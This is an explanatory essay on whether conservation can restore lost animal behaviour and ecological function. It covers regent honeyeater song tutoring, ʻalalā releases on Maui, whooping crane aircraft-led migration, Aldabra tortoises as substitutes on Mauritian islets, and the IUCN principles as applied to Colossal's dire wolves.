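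A newer release has gone much better. In late 2024 conservationists released five young ʻalalā on Maui, which has none of the native hawks that killed birds on Hawaiʻi Island. All five were alive in October 2026, according to Maui Now's *ʻAlalā reach milestones on Maui* (2026). They had survived several severe storms and were eating native fruits, insects, spiders and small vertebrates. One pair had built nests in two successive seasons but produced no chicks. The birds had become so territorial that the team dropped a plan to add two more, as Maui News' *All five endangered Hawaiian crows thriving nearly two years after Maui release* (2026) also reports. Conservationists are planning new releases on Hawaiʻi Island.

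This is good news for the ʻalalā, but the Maui release is an easier test than the earlier ones. The birds still visit feeders, and without hawks nobody can find out how well they would deal with one. They may also have learned some of their territorial behaviour from other birds. When the five survivors of the earlier releases returned to captivity in 2020, a project coordinator told Audubon that they could act as "really valuable mentors" for birds released later. If the Maui birds grew up hearing them, that may have helped the birds, but it makes their behaviour weaker evidence of what an ʻalalā does without a teacher.

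### Wild honeyeaters that learned the wrong song

The regent honeyeater provides clearer evidence of loss, because it has lost song in the wild. In *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021) surveyed the species between 2015 and 2019 and classified the songs of 146 wild males. They found that 27% did not sing the normal song of their region, including 12% that sang no regent honeyeater song and instead sang like other species, such as little wattlebirds and noisy friarbirds.

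Regent honeyeater fathers cannot teach their sons to sing, because they fall silent while raising them and drive them away before singing again. A young male has to find other adult males to copy, usually within his first year, after which his song is generally fixed. The males that sang other species' songs had fewer males of their own species around them, both within 1 km and 50 km. They had probably heard other species instead of their own at the age when they were learning.

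A lack of prompting cannot explain this, because the males did sing in natural habitat, but sang the wrong songs. Captivity also doesn't seem to suppress a song a bird already knows. Two males that sang the typical Blue Mountains song in the wild were still singing it at least 18 months later in captivity, whereas captive-bred males had shorter, simpler songs that differed from all wild ones, old and new. Two birds is a small sample, but this is the right comparison because it separates the effect of living in an aviary from the effect of growing up in one.

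Crates and colleagues also had a better way of checking songs than any yet reported for the released ʻalalā. They asked seven professional ornithologists to classify 20 recordings without knowing the team's answers, and the classifications agreed 89% of the time. A statistical analysis of the sounds separated atypical from normal songs with 93% accuracy. Researchers could mix broadcast calls from the 1990s with those of released ʻalalā and ask experts to sort them in the same way.

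Males that sang atypical songs were less likely to breed. Their odds of having a mate were about a tenth of those for males with the regional song. Even among males with mates, atypical singers were less likely to reach the egg stage, mainly because of those that sang a clipped version of the Blue Mountains song. Once a pair was nesting, the male's song made no detectable difference to whether young fledged. Five of the 18 males that sang only other species' songs still paired and nested.

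Crates and colleagues warn that these correlations do not prove that song caused the difference. Isolation could leave a male with both the wrong song and no female nearby, and at least four of those singing other species' songs were more than 100 km from the nearest known male. But isolation probably doesn't explain everything, because the clipped singers all lived in the Blue Mountains, the main breeding area, and were also less likely to have mates. Females may have rejected their song, or a hard early life may have made these males both worse singers and less attractive in other ways.

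The 27% may also be a little too high. Unpaired males sing more than paired ones, so surveyors can hear and classify them more easily. If atypical singers are more often unpaired, they will be overrepresented among the classified songs. Surveyors could not assign a song to 63 of the males in the survey's breeding analysis, so this bias could have had some effect.

The clipped song that Crates and colleagues counted as atypical has since become the usual one in the wild, so the penalty they measured may no longer apply. *Conserving avian vocal culture* reports that wild birds had the older song until 2020, and that the zoo males that have learned it are now its only source.

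### Antbirds that needed no teacher

Some birds sing normally without ever hearing their own species. In *Captive Rearing Experiments Confirm Song Development without Learning*, Touchton, Seddon and Tobias (2014) took spotted antbird eggs from nests in Panama and raised the chicks by hand in soundproofed chambers. Some chicks heard no song, and others heard recordings of a related species from the Amazon. Five birds survived to adulthood, two males that had heard no song and three females that had heard the recordings. They babbled, then practised fragments, and produced their first full adult songs between 79 and 138 days after hatching.

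The team compared these songs with those of 32 wild spotted antbirds, using 19 measurements of pitch and timing condensed into a few combined scores, and found no significant differences. A separate analysis grouped all five captive birds with wild members of their own species rather than with the species on the recordings.

A sample of five birds could easily miss a modest difference, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was none. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, would have been more convincing. Still, the analysis clearly distinguished the two wild species, so it would probably have detected a large error. A female that had heard the Amazonian species sang notes with unusual peaks that resembled that species' song, so Touchton and colleagues do not rule out a small amount of learning.

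Antbirds belong to the suboscines, a group of about 1,150 species that mostly seem not to learn their songs. Honeyeaters and crows belong to the oscines, in which song learning is well established. An antbird largely inherits the information it needs to develop its song, so breeding passes that information on. A learned song may not reach the next generation even when breeding succeeds, because birds have to hear it from other birds.

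In a simple model of a learned song, each young male copies one older male at random, but one in ten finds no suitable teacher and picks up some other song, which later males may copy. The share of males singing the original song falls to 90% after one generation, 81% after two and about 35% after ten. If all the young males grow up away from teachers, as captive honeyeaters did, the share falls to zero in the first generation. An innate song would stay at 100% in both cases, unless captivity changed the birds' inherited traits or the development of their bodies.

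Conservation targets can overlook this difference. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service judges that the ʻalalā's breeding programme has preserved as much of the species' 2003 genetic diversity as possible. But none of the species' recovery criteria mentions calls or any other specific behaviour. One criterion does require wild populations to persist without additions from captivity, which would test many behaviours at once.

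It is still uncertain where the ʻalalā's broadcast call falls between these extremes. Crows can learn calls, but the released birds produced one that served the same purpose without any wild adults to copy. They may have inherited the old call, invented a new one, or learned parts of the old one from other captive birds. Raising chicks in silence, as Touchton and colleagues did, might help settle this, but only five of their 32 eggs produced a bird that completed the experiment, and few people would want to risk such losses in a species of about 115. Comparing the tapes from the 1990s with Justice's videos would put no birds at risk.

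## Can people teach animals a behaviour that few or none are left to show?

If the ʻalalā has lost its broadcast call, conservationists could try playing recordings from the 1990s to young birds. Zoos tried this with the regent honeyeater, but recordings alone did not work. Young males learned the old Blue Mountains song only when they lived with an adult that sang it, and in 2020 the zoos had just two such adults. Appleby and colleagues used them to bring the song back into the captive population, but it is difficult to prove that the copy matches the original.

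### Two tutors and a loudspeaker

The two males came to Taronga Zoo in Sydney from the wild in 2019. Over three breeding seasons from 2020, the team moved young zoo-bred males into tutoring aviaries there and at a sister zoo in Dubbo. The birds were about 30 days old, roughly when their fathers start chasing them away, and they stayed for four to seven months. Some groups heard recordings of 25 wild males. Speakers played a two-second song from sunrise to sunset, about every 25 seconds at the busiest times of day, and the team doubled the rate in the second season. Other groups had a live tutor, and a control group had neither.

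| Treatment | Season | Young males per group | Tutor | Extra distance from the average wild song (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2020–21 | 9 | None | 2.16 (0.40) |
| Recordings, large group | 2020–21 | 9 | None | 1.35 (0.30) |
| Live tutor, large group | 2020–21 | 13 | One wild male | 2.66 (0.34) |
| Recordings, small groups | 2021–22 | 4 and 5 | None | 2.41 (0.38) |
| Live tutor and recordings, small groups | 2021–23 | 4, 4, 4 and 5 | One male per group, wild or zoo-bred | −0.21 (0.30) |
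| Live tutors, small groups | 2022–23 | 5, 5 and 4 | Two zoo-bred males per group | −0.10 (0.36) |

No young male learned the song in the first season. The 13 that shared a tutor overwhelmed him with their practising, and often practised with one another instead. In the second season the team gave each tutor only four pupils and kept the recordings playing, and all eight pupils learned songs close to the old one. Appleby says in The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival* (2026) that pupils first attempted the old song after about three months. Four of the eight became tutors in the third season, and their pupils also learned the song, including some that never heard the recordings.

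By the end, 32 of the males in the zoos (42%) sang songs that the team could not statistically distinguish from the old wild song. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Critically Endangered Bird’s Song Was About to Disappear*, more than half of zoo-bred males now sing something close to it.

Appleby and colleagues attribute the success to live contact and small groups. The evidence for live contact is convincing, because small groups that had only recordings failed to learn the song. The effect of group size is less clear. The large group's tutor arrived after the oldest pupils had gone two and a half months without one, so he may have missed the age at which they learned best. The team had to fit the experiment around the zoos' breeding work, so it could not vary one thing at a time. For example, all the groups that had only recordings were in Dubbo, while most of those with live tutors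 were in Sydney. But one group in Dubbo had live tutors and also learned the song, so the choice of zoo probably does not explain the result.

Some birds do learn from recordings. *Conserving avian vocal culture* cites an experiment in which wild savannah sparrows learned songs from loudspeakers. It also cites one in which captive zebra finches, starting with birds that had never heard an adult, developed a song like the wild one within four generations. The untutored honeyeaters in the control group may also have shifted slightly towards their species' wild song, since their songs were considerably closer to it than those of earlier zoo birds. But 25 years after the colony began, their songs were still far from the wild one.

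For the honeyeater, the answer depends on whether any adults that can sing the song are left. Two adults were enough to restart it, but 25 good recordings were not. Appleby and colleagues advise other breeding programmes to record songs before a population crashes and to keep live adults that can sing them.

### How the team measured a song

Software split each song into syllables, and the team took nine measurements of its sound. They averaged these over several songs from each bird, then compared the birds in two ways.

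One was discriminant analysis, which starts with groups the researcher has already labelled, such as wild males and each set of pupils, and looks for the combinations of measurements that best separate them. If zoo songs were slightly shorter and slightly higher in pitch than wild ones, neither difference might be clear by itself, but a score that combines them could separate the groups well. The team plotted each group's average score with a circle showing its margin of error. Only the circles of the two successful groups overlapped the wild one.

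The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a song is compared with the average wild song. It counts differences in units of normal variation and allows for measurements that tend to vary together:

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\, S^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* is the list of measurements for one bird, *μ* is the list of averages for the reference songs, and *S* records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. For example, if we measure only length and pitch, a pupil's song might be two standard deviations longer than average and one standard deviation higher in pitch (a standard deviation is a typical amount of variation). If length and pitch are unrelated in wild songs, the distance is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2. If longer wild songs are usually lower, with a correlation of −0.5, the distance is about 3.1, because a song that is both long and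 high is unusual.

The last column of the table compares these distances across groups. A distance cannot be negative, so the figures must be relative to a baseline, almost certainly the distance of wild males from their own average. Wild males differ from one another, so that baseline is not zero. If the nine measurements are normally distributed, a typical wild male would be about 2.9 units from the average. The figure of −0.10 therefore means that pupils with live tutors in small groups were, on average, very slightly closer to the average wild song than wild males were.

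The published table contains some mistakes. Dividing each estimate by its standard error should give the t value, and allowing for rounding, it does in four of the six rows. For the large group with recordings, the table gives −0.72 instead of 4.5. The t value for the live tutor and recordings is also −0.72, so someone probably copied it into the wrong row. For the control group, the table gives 11.39 instead of 5.4. A t value of 11.39 would fit an estimate of about 4.56, which would make the control group the furthest from the wild song, as Appleby and colleagues describe it in the text. They also describe the large group with a live tutor as closer to the wild song than the groups with recordings, but the table shows the opposite. The group sizes sum to 71 birds, but the text gives 66.

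These mistakes make any ranking of the failed methods unreliable. They matter less for the two methods that worked, because their rows agree with each other and with the text.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test assumes that two groups do not differ and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. As with the antbirds, a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. With a standard error of 0.36, a test at the usual 5% level would detect a true difference of 1 about 79% of the time, but a true difference of 0.5 only about 28% of the time. A researcher who wanted to report that two songs were "indistinguishable" could therefore make that result more likely by recording fewer birds.

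An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. It assumes that the difference is at least as large as the chosen margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. The easiest way to do this is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and see whether all of it lies inside the margin. (The figure is 90% because the test allows a 5% chance of error in each direction.)

For the pupils with live tutors in small groups, the interval is −0.10 ± 1.645 × 0.36, or about −0.69 to 0.49. The margin used here is 0.5, chosen only for illustration. The interval extends past −0.5, so the test has not shown that the pupils match the wild males, even though the difference is far from significant. If the estimate stayed the same, the team would need a little over twice as many birds in each group to meet this margin.

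The songs fail because they may be too close to the average. The lower end of the interval matters if the aim is to match the reference distribution. If every pupil sang exactly the average song, the average distance would be zero, but the variety among wild males would be lost. The pupils would narrowly pass a test that ruled out only songs too far from the average. Loss of variety is a realistic concern because the pupils that had only live tutors resembled their own tutor more closely than the wild average. With so few tutors, each generation could sound more alike than the last. Comparing how much songs vary within each group, as well as how far they are from the average, would help to detect this.

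A margin should be based on biology. Researchers could play females a range of songs, from nearly perfect to poor, and find the smallest difference that changes how they respond. Earlier work by the same team found that zoo-bred females preferred the songs of zoo-bred males to unfamiliar wild songs, so females do notice some differences. Even without such a margin, the result is good evidence that tutoring made a large difference. The interval rules out a gap as large as that in any of the four groups that failed, unless the mistakes in the table are more serious than they appear.

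The reference songs came from the same recordings that the speakers played, so the comparison was not a held-out test for pupils that heard them. The groups with only live tutors give stronger evidence because they had not heard the recordings. The team recorded the pupils when they were between two and a half and seven months old, and some may not have settled on their adult songs. But four of the pupils still sang well enough a year later to teach others.

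### The old song or the current one?

*Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2024) documents the wild birds' switch to the clipped song between 2015 and 2022. Among wild males with identifiable songs, the share singing the old song fell from 73% to none, while the share singing the clipped version rose from 5% to 91%.

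At least one wild male may still know the old song. Conservationists banded and released him at Myall Lakes in 2019, on the trip that supplied tutors for the zoo. In November 2025 observers saw him calling at a newly released bird. He knows the old song if he sings what the tutors sang.

The change also suggests that clipped singers used to do badly in large part because their song was unusual. If the problem had been the song's simplicity, they should have gone on struggling after it became normal. Instead, their odds of having a mate were about four times as high in 2020–2022 as in 2015–2019. Among those with mates, the share that reached the egg stage rose from 25% to 62.5%, although the earlier figure comes from only eight birds. This is the best argument for teaching zoo birds the current song, because conservationists release them to breed with wild birds, and wild females now grow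 up hearing the clipped song.

Appleby and colleagues defend teaching the old song in their paper on tutoring. They accept that it could make it harder for released males to find mates at first, but they put more weight on the species' long-term recovery. The clipped song may be a symptom of the species' decline, and might worsen it if it hinders breeding. A programme that followed the wild song could also always be out of date, because breeding and tutoring a generation of birds takes years. The zoos hold most or all of the remaining birds that know the old song, and released birds make up a growing share of the wild population, so releases might be able to restore it in the wild. The Star also quotes Appleby as saying the traditional song has some intrinsic value.

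Some evidence suggests that the old song was better for breeding. Males singing the clipped song in 2020–2022 had about a third the odds of reaching the egg stage with their mates as males singing the usual regional songs in 2015–2019. But the population also became sparser between those periods and may have had fewer females for each male, so the song may not be the cause. The same comparison found no significant difference in how often males had mates, but a large difference is still possible because the 90% interval runs from odds less than a third as high to odds about 25% higher.

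Teaching the old song is probably a reasonable gamble. The clipped song is the old one without its last three syllables, so a female that knows only the clipped version would find the start of the old one familiar. If zoos taught only the clipped song, they would lose the old one when the last captive birds that sing it died, but if they teach the old song, they can still catch clipped singers from the wild. Teaching the old song therefore keeps both songs available, but this does not show that a male released today will do better with it, and the statistical match with recordings from 2015–2017 cannot show that either. The most direct test would be to tutor some males in each song, release them together and compare how many find mates.

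### What has happened since the birds left the zoo

In October 2025 conservationists released 69 zoo-bred honeyeaters in the Tomalpin Woodlands, north of Sydney. This was the largest release so far in New South Wales, according to BirdLife Australia's *A record-breaking Regent Honeyeater release season* (2025). Many of the birds had learned from the tutors, and staff could hear wild-type song from the holding tents. In March 2026 the researchers were still planning to track how tutored birds fared and whether wild chicks learned the song.

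The clearest success so far came from a male that the zoos had released three years earlier. BirdLife Australia's *2025 Regent Honeyeater Community Update #1* (2025) reports that he paired with a wild female and they fledged two chicks. Staff thought he had learned wild song from the wild birds he lived among after his release. If so, he probably learned the clipped version, because hardly any wild males were singing anything else by then. His success is encouraging for zoo-bred males, but it supports the case for the current song at least as much as for the old one.

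His case also casts some doubt on the view that males fix their song in their first year, unless he was still young when he left the zoo. Another male, released in 2024, used both zoo and wild calls and eventually attracted a female. In the same woodland, a wild male that sang like a wattlebird raised two fledglings with a wild female. A male can clearly breed without the right song, though none of these cases shows that song is unimportant.

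Survival figures from older releases are harder to interpret. Taronga's *Regent Honeyeater study* followed 285 birds released in Victoria. Fledglings that had heard wild honeyeater song in their aviaries had a 75% chance of surviving, compared with 63% for the others. It is not obvious why hearing song would help a bird survive. The aviaries may have differed in other ways, or contact with wild birds may have taught the fledglings something else.

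The tutoring experiment also measured only song, which is one part of how these birds choose mates. Young females, which do not sing, lived in the same aviaries and heard the same tutors, but the team did not test which songs they preferred. Females might therefore still prefer the zoo version, even when a male sings the old song perfectly.

### Cranes that followed an aircraft

Birds can also lose a migration route. By the 1940s fewer than 25 whooping cranes remained, and none could show young birds the way from Wisconsin to Florida. When conservationists began a new eastern population in 2001, they raised chicks by hand and taught them the route with ultralight aircraft. *Ontogenetic shifts from social to experiential learning drive avian migration timing*, which uses records from this population, describes the training. The chicks first became attached to people in costumes, then learned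 to follow an aircraft on the ground, and later practised flying behind it for several months. The first autumn flight was 1,300 miles, according to the University of Maryland's *Whooping cranes stay the course when they follow a wise old bird*. After that, the birds migrated without help.

*Social learning of migratory performance* (Mueller, O'Hara and colleagues, 2013) measured success by how far birds strayed from a straight line on these later journeys. One-year-olds strayed an average of 60 miles when they flew without older birds and less than 40 when they flew with them. Seven years of experience in a group improved accuracy by 38%, while genetic relatedness had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that cranes learn part of their navigation from older birds. It does not show how cranes would have managed without the aircraft, because all the birds had the same training.

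Researchers can measure deviation from a straight line without any original migrants for comparison. But a straight flight isn't necessarily faithful to the original behaviour, since the cranes that once used the route may have flown along rivers or around bad weather. *Experience drives innovation of new migration patterns of whooping cranes* reports that groups with older birds in the new population later began wintering at new sites short of the old destination, and the rest of the population followed. Measured against the taught route, this is a growing error, but the birds may simply have found better places to spend the winter.

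Conservationists have also led hand-raised northern bald ibises across the Alps behind small aircraft. The species had disappeared from central Europe centuries earlier, so people had to choose the route, and the first birds to return from Italy unaided had no wild migrants to follow. However, aircraft training is not a general remedy. According to *Social learning and culture in birds*, many other birds inherit much of their sense of direction, and the strongest evidence for learned migration comes from a few long-lived groups that travel in families, such as geese and cranes.

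The cranes migrated successfully but had trouble raising young. In 2013 the University of Maryland reported that they were struggling to breed, and Mueller suggested that this might improve with age, as their navigation had. Thompson, Caven and colleagues (2025), in *Whooping Crane Chick Survival in the Reintroduced Eastern Migratory Population*, found that only 36 of the 194 chicks that hatched between 2006 and 2023 survived to fledge, or about 19%, compared with 36% in an older study of the remaining wild population, which breeds in Canada. The eastern population fell from more than 100 birds in 2013 to about 75 in 2024.

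Nobody could have predicted from the cranes' migration records that most of their chicks would die. A good result on one behaviour is evidence about another only if both depend on the same things, and flying to Florida has little in common with guarding a chick in a marsh. The cranes' performance varies even within breeding. They form pairs, defend territories, build nests and lay fertile eggs, so they would have scored well on a checklist of normal breeding behaviour while most of their chicks were dying.

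The evidence for poor parenting as an explanation is weak. Blackflies drive some cranes off their nests, and chicks with a sibling are more likely to die. Experience helps, much as Mueller had hoped. Thompson and colleagues estimate that a chick has a 13% chance of fledging if its parents are nesting together for the first time, and 35% if they have been together for 12 years. Too many adults die before then, often from predators, power lines or gunshots.

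Whether the parents had grown up in captivity or in the wild made no significant difference to their chicks' survival. But few chicks had wild-hatched parents, so this comparison could easily have missed an effect of captivity.

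## When does a substitute species count as replacing an extinct one?

Researchers could at least compare the eastern cranes' chicks with those of wild cranes in Canada. They can't make such a comparison for an extinct species, so conservationists who release a substitute usually judge it by what it does in the ecosystem, such as spreading seeds, grazing or hunting. They can measure much of this today, but a substitute can do one of these things well and still differ from the original in most other ways.

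### From resemblance to function

The IUCN's 2016 principles define a proxy as a substitute that represents the extinct species "in some sense", for example in its appearance, behaviour or ecology. This definition is broad enough that a cow with the colouring of an aurochs could meet it. But the principles' goal is a functional equivalent, and the cow would be one only if she also restored lost ecological processes. A functional equivalent need not look like the extinct species or be closely related to it.

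The principles describe three ways of making a proxy. Back-breeding means mating living relatives or descendants of the extinct animal to bring out chosen traits, often just its appearance. Cloning puts the nucleus of a preserved cell into the egg of a related species. Because the cell must be intact, cloning suits only recently extinct species. By 2016 scientists had cloned one extinct animal, a Pyrenean ibex called the bucardo, and the kid died minutes after its birth in 2003. Genome engineering means editing the cells of a living relative to match DNA from the extinct animal's remains.

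Even a perfect clone would differ from the original because an organism also depends on the environment in which it develops (Shapiro, 2016). A clone would grow inside a mother of another species and have no adults of its own kind to learn from. If cloning a songbird were possible, the clone would face the same shortage of tutors as the zoo honeyeaters.

McCauley (2016) also argues that de-extinction should concentrate on functional equivalents, and notes that few people had asked whether its products could fill the extinct species' ecological roles. *De-extinction beyond species* goes further, treating an animal's ancestry as much less important than its effects. It proposes returning domesticated large herbivores to recovering European landscapes as a new category of "ecosystem engineer" livestock, without seeking wild-animal status for them.

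### What the IUCN asks for before a release

Under the principles, a project needs a positive reason to expect a conservation benefit. Its planners must also consider whether a living species could fill the same role, since moving one would probably be cheaper and its effects easier to predict. A manufactured proxy is worth releasing only if it would do better than the living species. Local communities have to give informed consent, and the risk assessment should treat the proxy as a non-native species even inside the extinct animal's old range. A confined trial comes first, with limits on unwanted effects set in advance and a plan for removing every animal if something goes wrong.

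The IUCN expects the risks of using a substitute species to grow with the time since extinction, the change in the environment and the genetic distance between the substitute and the original. It also expects them to grow with the amount of critical behaviour that animals must learn from experienced members of their species. An extinct songbird or crane would therefore be a worse candidate for replacement than an animal that inherits most of the behaviour it needs.

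The principles require each project to define success before it starts, with stated goals and tangible objectives, but they set no minimum for how much of a lost function a proxy should restore. A project could aim to restore a tenth of the original seed dispersal and count as a success if it met that goal. The principles also don't explain how to find out what the extinct animal contributed, which is often the hardest part.

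### Tortoises and ebony trees

The Indian Ocean island of Mauritius had two species of giant tortoise found nowhere else, both now extinct. Conservationists have released Aldabra giant tortoises from the Seychelles on two of the islets off Mauritius to take their place.

Ile aux Aigrettes, a 25-hectare islet, once had a forest of native ebony. Loggers cut much of it for firewood until the early 1980s, and the worst-hit areas had not recovered decades later. Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested whether this was because no remaining animal could swallow the large fruits and carry the seeds away. They mapped the islet's 3,518 adult ebony trees in 2007 and found that tortoises introduced in 2000 had carried seeds into the logged areas, where seedlings were growing, according to the University of Bristol's *Giant tortoises show rewilding can work*. Scientific American's *Tortoises to the Rescue*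 reports that the herd had grown from four to 19 by 2009 and left more than 500 dense patches of seedlings.

Passing through a tortoise also helped the seeds to sprout. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Thousands of Giant Tortoises Anchor a Thriving Ecosystem on Aldabra*, Dennis Hansen, one of the researchers, estimates that 2% or 3% of ebony seeds germinate without a tortoise, compared with 80% after passing through one.

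This is good evidence that the tortoises restored the dispersal of ebony seeds. But the test compared dispersal with and without these tortoises. It could not compare them with the extinct species, which may have carried seeds further or destroyed more of them.

The choice of measurement can also change the verdict. *Seed Dispersal and Establishment of Endangered Plants on Oceanic Islands* (Hansen, Kaiser and Müller, 2008) concerns the tree *Syzygium mamillatum*, another endangered Mauritian species. The team fed three captive Aldabra tortoises 320 fruits containing about 685 seeds. Of these seeds, 108 came out whole, and about 18% of those sprouted, compared with 47% of seeds cleaned by hand. Roughly three in every 100 seeds eaten therefore became seedlings.

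Those few seedlings grew taller than the others, and a tortoise would normally have carried them as seeds away from the parent tree, since insects and disease do the most damage close to it. Over a little more than a year, 48% of seedlings near a parent survived, compared with 78% of those further away. The team found no saplings near the parents, so probably almost nothing there lives beyond three or four years. The tortoises would look harmful if the team counted only sprouted seeds, but counting trees that reach maturity might show that the tree species depends on them.

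Hansen and colleagues also tested three domestic turkeys as stand-ins for the dodo, which had a similar gizzard with grinding stones. The turkeys ate 105 fruits and destroyed every seed, so the team concluded that they were unsuitable for dispersing this tree. But dodos may have destroyed the seeds too, in which case the turkeys imitated them faithfully. Tests of function usually measure whether an animal does what conservationists want, which may not be what the extinct animal did.

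### A wider test on Round Island

The second islet, Round Island, covers 219 hectares and has had free-roaming tortoises since 2008. In *Impacts of herbivory by ecological replacements on an island ecosystem*, Moorhouse-Gann, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) used a 2003 plant survey as a baseline and repeated it in 2015. In 2015 they surveyed 90 plots, 48 with signs of tortoises and 42 without. Including both helped them separate the tortoises' effects from island-wide changes, because the island was still recovering from goats and rabbits that conservationists had removed by 1986.

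| Possible function | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Spreading palm seeds | 35 clusters of palm seedlings away from adult trees, all in plots with tortoises |
| Keeping vegetation open | 5% less herb cover and 13% more bare ground than in plots without tortoises |
| Restoring plants adapted to grazing | Most of the 14 candidate plants rare or absent in both surveys |
| Controlling invasive plants | More of one invasive herb, *Desmodium incanum*, where tortoises lived |

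The result for palms is the most convincing. All 11 plots with seedling clusters were tortoise plots, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,800 if tortoises had no connection with the clusters. Tortoises are by far the most likely cause, because no other animal on the island can drop several palm seeds in one place. This is not proof, because the tortoises chose where to go, and their plots were flatter and shadier on average.

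The tortoises may be helping the invasive herb as well. The herb withstands heavy grazing, and the team found its remains in 44 of 50 droppings. A study of palm seeds alone would have missed this.

The missing plants are harder to interpret. Moorhouse-Gann and colleagues hypothesise that tortoises once maintained patches of low native plants on Round Island, based on early records, the defences of surviving plants and the ecology of other grazed places, including Aldabra. Part of the standard for judging Aldabra tortoises as substitutes therefore comes from their own home. If the extinct tortoises had created a different kind of vegetation, this standard could make Aldabra tortoises look like a closer match than they are.

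The plants' failure to return does not show that the tortoises graze in the wrong way, because the soil has probably run out of the right seeds and the original tortoises might have failed too. Most of the roughly 350 tortoises on the island in 2015 were also young, and larger adults would probably have more effect. The population had nearly doubled by the end of 2020, but the natural density may have been higher still. *Non-native megaherbivores* quotes François Leguat, who settled on the island of Rodrigues more than 300 years ago and saw "two or three thousand of them in a Flock".

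Moorhouse-Gann (2022) writes in *Seven years of rewilding with giant tortoises* that whether rewilding with tortoises works depends on the project's goals. On Round Island the goal is a self-sustaining ecosystem, but wardens still plant and water native species there.

### Inferring function from traits

Field tests take years, so researchers also compare the traits of extinct and living animals, such as body size, diet and digestion. Each species is a point in a space with one axis per trait, and a group's functional richness is the amount of that space it covers. According to *After the mammoths*, Lundgren and colleagues (2020) found that introduced herbivores had restored 47% of the functional richness lost since the late Pleistocene in South America and over 100% in Australia.

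An introduced species can fully restore richness, measured here as the span of diets, without restoring the old roles. On a hypothetical continent, grass once made up between 20% and 80% of each herbivore's diet, a span of 60 points. Extinctions leave only species between 40% and 60%, a span of 20. If people then introduce an animal that eats only grass, the span is 60 points again, from 40% to 100%. But no species now eats as small a share of grass as some of the extinct ones did, and the introduced animal eats a larger share than any of them did.

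*After the mammoths* reports that adding introduced species can produce a mix of traits unlike either the modern or the Pleistocene one. In *The Late‐Quaternary Extinctions Gave Rise to Functionally Novel Herbivore Assemblages*, Schowanek, Davis and colleagues found widespread differences between today's large herbivores and those that would be present without the extinctions. The British Ecological Society's *The forgotten fauna* reports that introduced species on islands, such as rats, mostly have different traits from the extinct seed-eaters and may be changing forests in new ways.

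All these studies infer animals' ecological effects from their traits. They have no observations of the extinct animals grazing, and they do not measure how the introduced ones have changed the vegetation. Schowanek and colleagues call for more evidence on these changes. The inference can fail even when researchers know an animal's diet in detail. On Round Island, the tortoises' food preferences did not predict which plants would spread or decline. Aldabra tortoises eat the fruit of both ebony and *Syzygium*, but they improve germination in ebony and reduce it in *Syzygium*.

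Preserved droppings are direct evidence of what an extinct animal ate, so comparing them with a possible substitute's droppings is a better test than comparing the two species' traits. New Zealand's moa were large plant-eating birds that died out in the fifteenth century, and some people have suggested that introduced deer and hares now fill their role. Wood and Wilmshurst (2019), in *Comparing the effects of asynchronous herbivores on New Zealand montane vegetation communities*, compared pollen in droppings that moa and the introduced animals had left at the same site. Few extinct animals have left preserved droppings where a possible substitute now feeds.

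### The parts of a genome that stay missing

Genome engineers face a different gap in the record. Old DNA survives in short fragments, which researchers put in order by matching them to the genome of a living relative. They cannot place fragments from regions where the two genomes have diverged too far.

In *Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat*, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to reconstruct the genome of a rat that died out between 1898 and 1908, using the well-studied genome of its close relative, the Norway brown rat, as a reference. They sequenced the extinct rat's DNA more than 60 times over, so a shortage of data was not the main reason they failed to recover nearly 5% of the genome. For 1,661 genes they recovered less than 90% of the sequence, and 26 genes were missing entirely.

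The gaps in the recovered genome fell disproportionately on genes involved in immunity and smell. The genome is therefore a biased sample, and collecting more of the same fragments would not correct it. The IUCN's principles describe filling such gaps with DNA from the nearest living relative. This would tend to make the new animal resemble a brown rat where the two species differed most.

How much a wrong sense of smell matters in a substitute for the Christmas Island rat depends on the substitute's purpose. It might still dig burrows and eat seeds much as the extinct rat did. But rats use smell to find food, choose mates and avoid predators, so errors in it could affect many behaviours. Without a living Christmas Island rat, nobody could check which behaviours differed.

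### The dire wolf dispute

Colossal's dire wolves raised many of these problems in 2025. The company made 20 edits in 14 genes of the grey wolf genome, and three pups were born. The IUCN Canid Specialist Group refused to call them proxies, citing the IUCN's principles, and pointed out that grey wolves and dire wolves differ in thousands of genes. Colossal has published the opposite case, going through the 38 principles and concluding that the project "firmly aligns" with them.

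The two sides partly agree. Colossal accepts that grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological role, that re-creating Pleistocene ecosystems is not feasible and that significant differences from the original species are inevitable. It has no plans to release the animals from their 2,000-acre preserve and says they are primarily models for developing conservation technology, rather than ecological proxies. The specialists praise the isolation and editing of cells from a grey wolf's blood as a significant breakthrough and think gene editing could one day help species by removing harmful mutations.

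| Question | Colossal | Canid specialists | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the animals resemble dire wolves? | Sequencing confirmed the planned edits | No evidence that they resemble dire wolves or differ physically from grey wolves | Fact |
| Must a proxy have an ecological role? | No, better technology is a sufficient benefit | Yes, it should restore ecosystem function | Standard |
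| Does the project help living species? | Yes, related methods produced four cloned red wolves | The edited pups contribute nothing to conservation | Partly both |
| Could it do harm? | New sources of funding, and no release planned | It may distract from protecting habitats and endanger grey wolves' protection | Fact, but hard to measure |

Researchers could settle part of the first question by comparing the animals' skeletons with dire wolf bones and with the skeletons of grey wolves raised in the same conditions. Sequencing is not enough, because it shows only that the edits are present, not what they do to the animal. Bones would not settle how a dire wolf hunted or raised its young, and the specialists rightly stress how little anyone knows about this. But their argument may be too strict, because if limited knowledge of behaviour rules out a proxy, almost no animal that died out thousands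 of years ago could have one.

The specialists have the better reading of the IUCN principles on the standard a proxy species must meet. The IUCN wants a proxy to do its ecological job better than any living alternative could, and Colossal concedes that the grey wolf already does the job in question. The IUCN also states that permanent captivity for every animal should not be the expected outcome, and that release is necessary to achieve the conservation goals.

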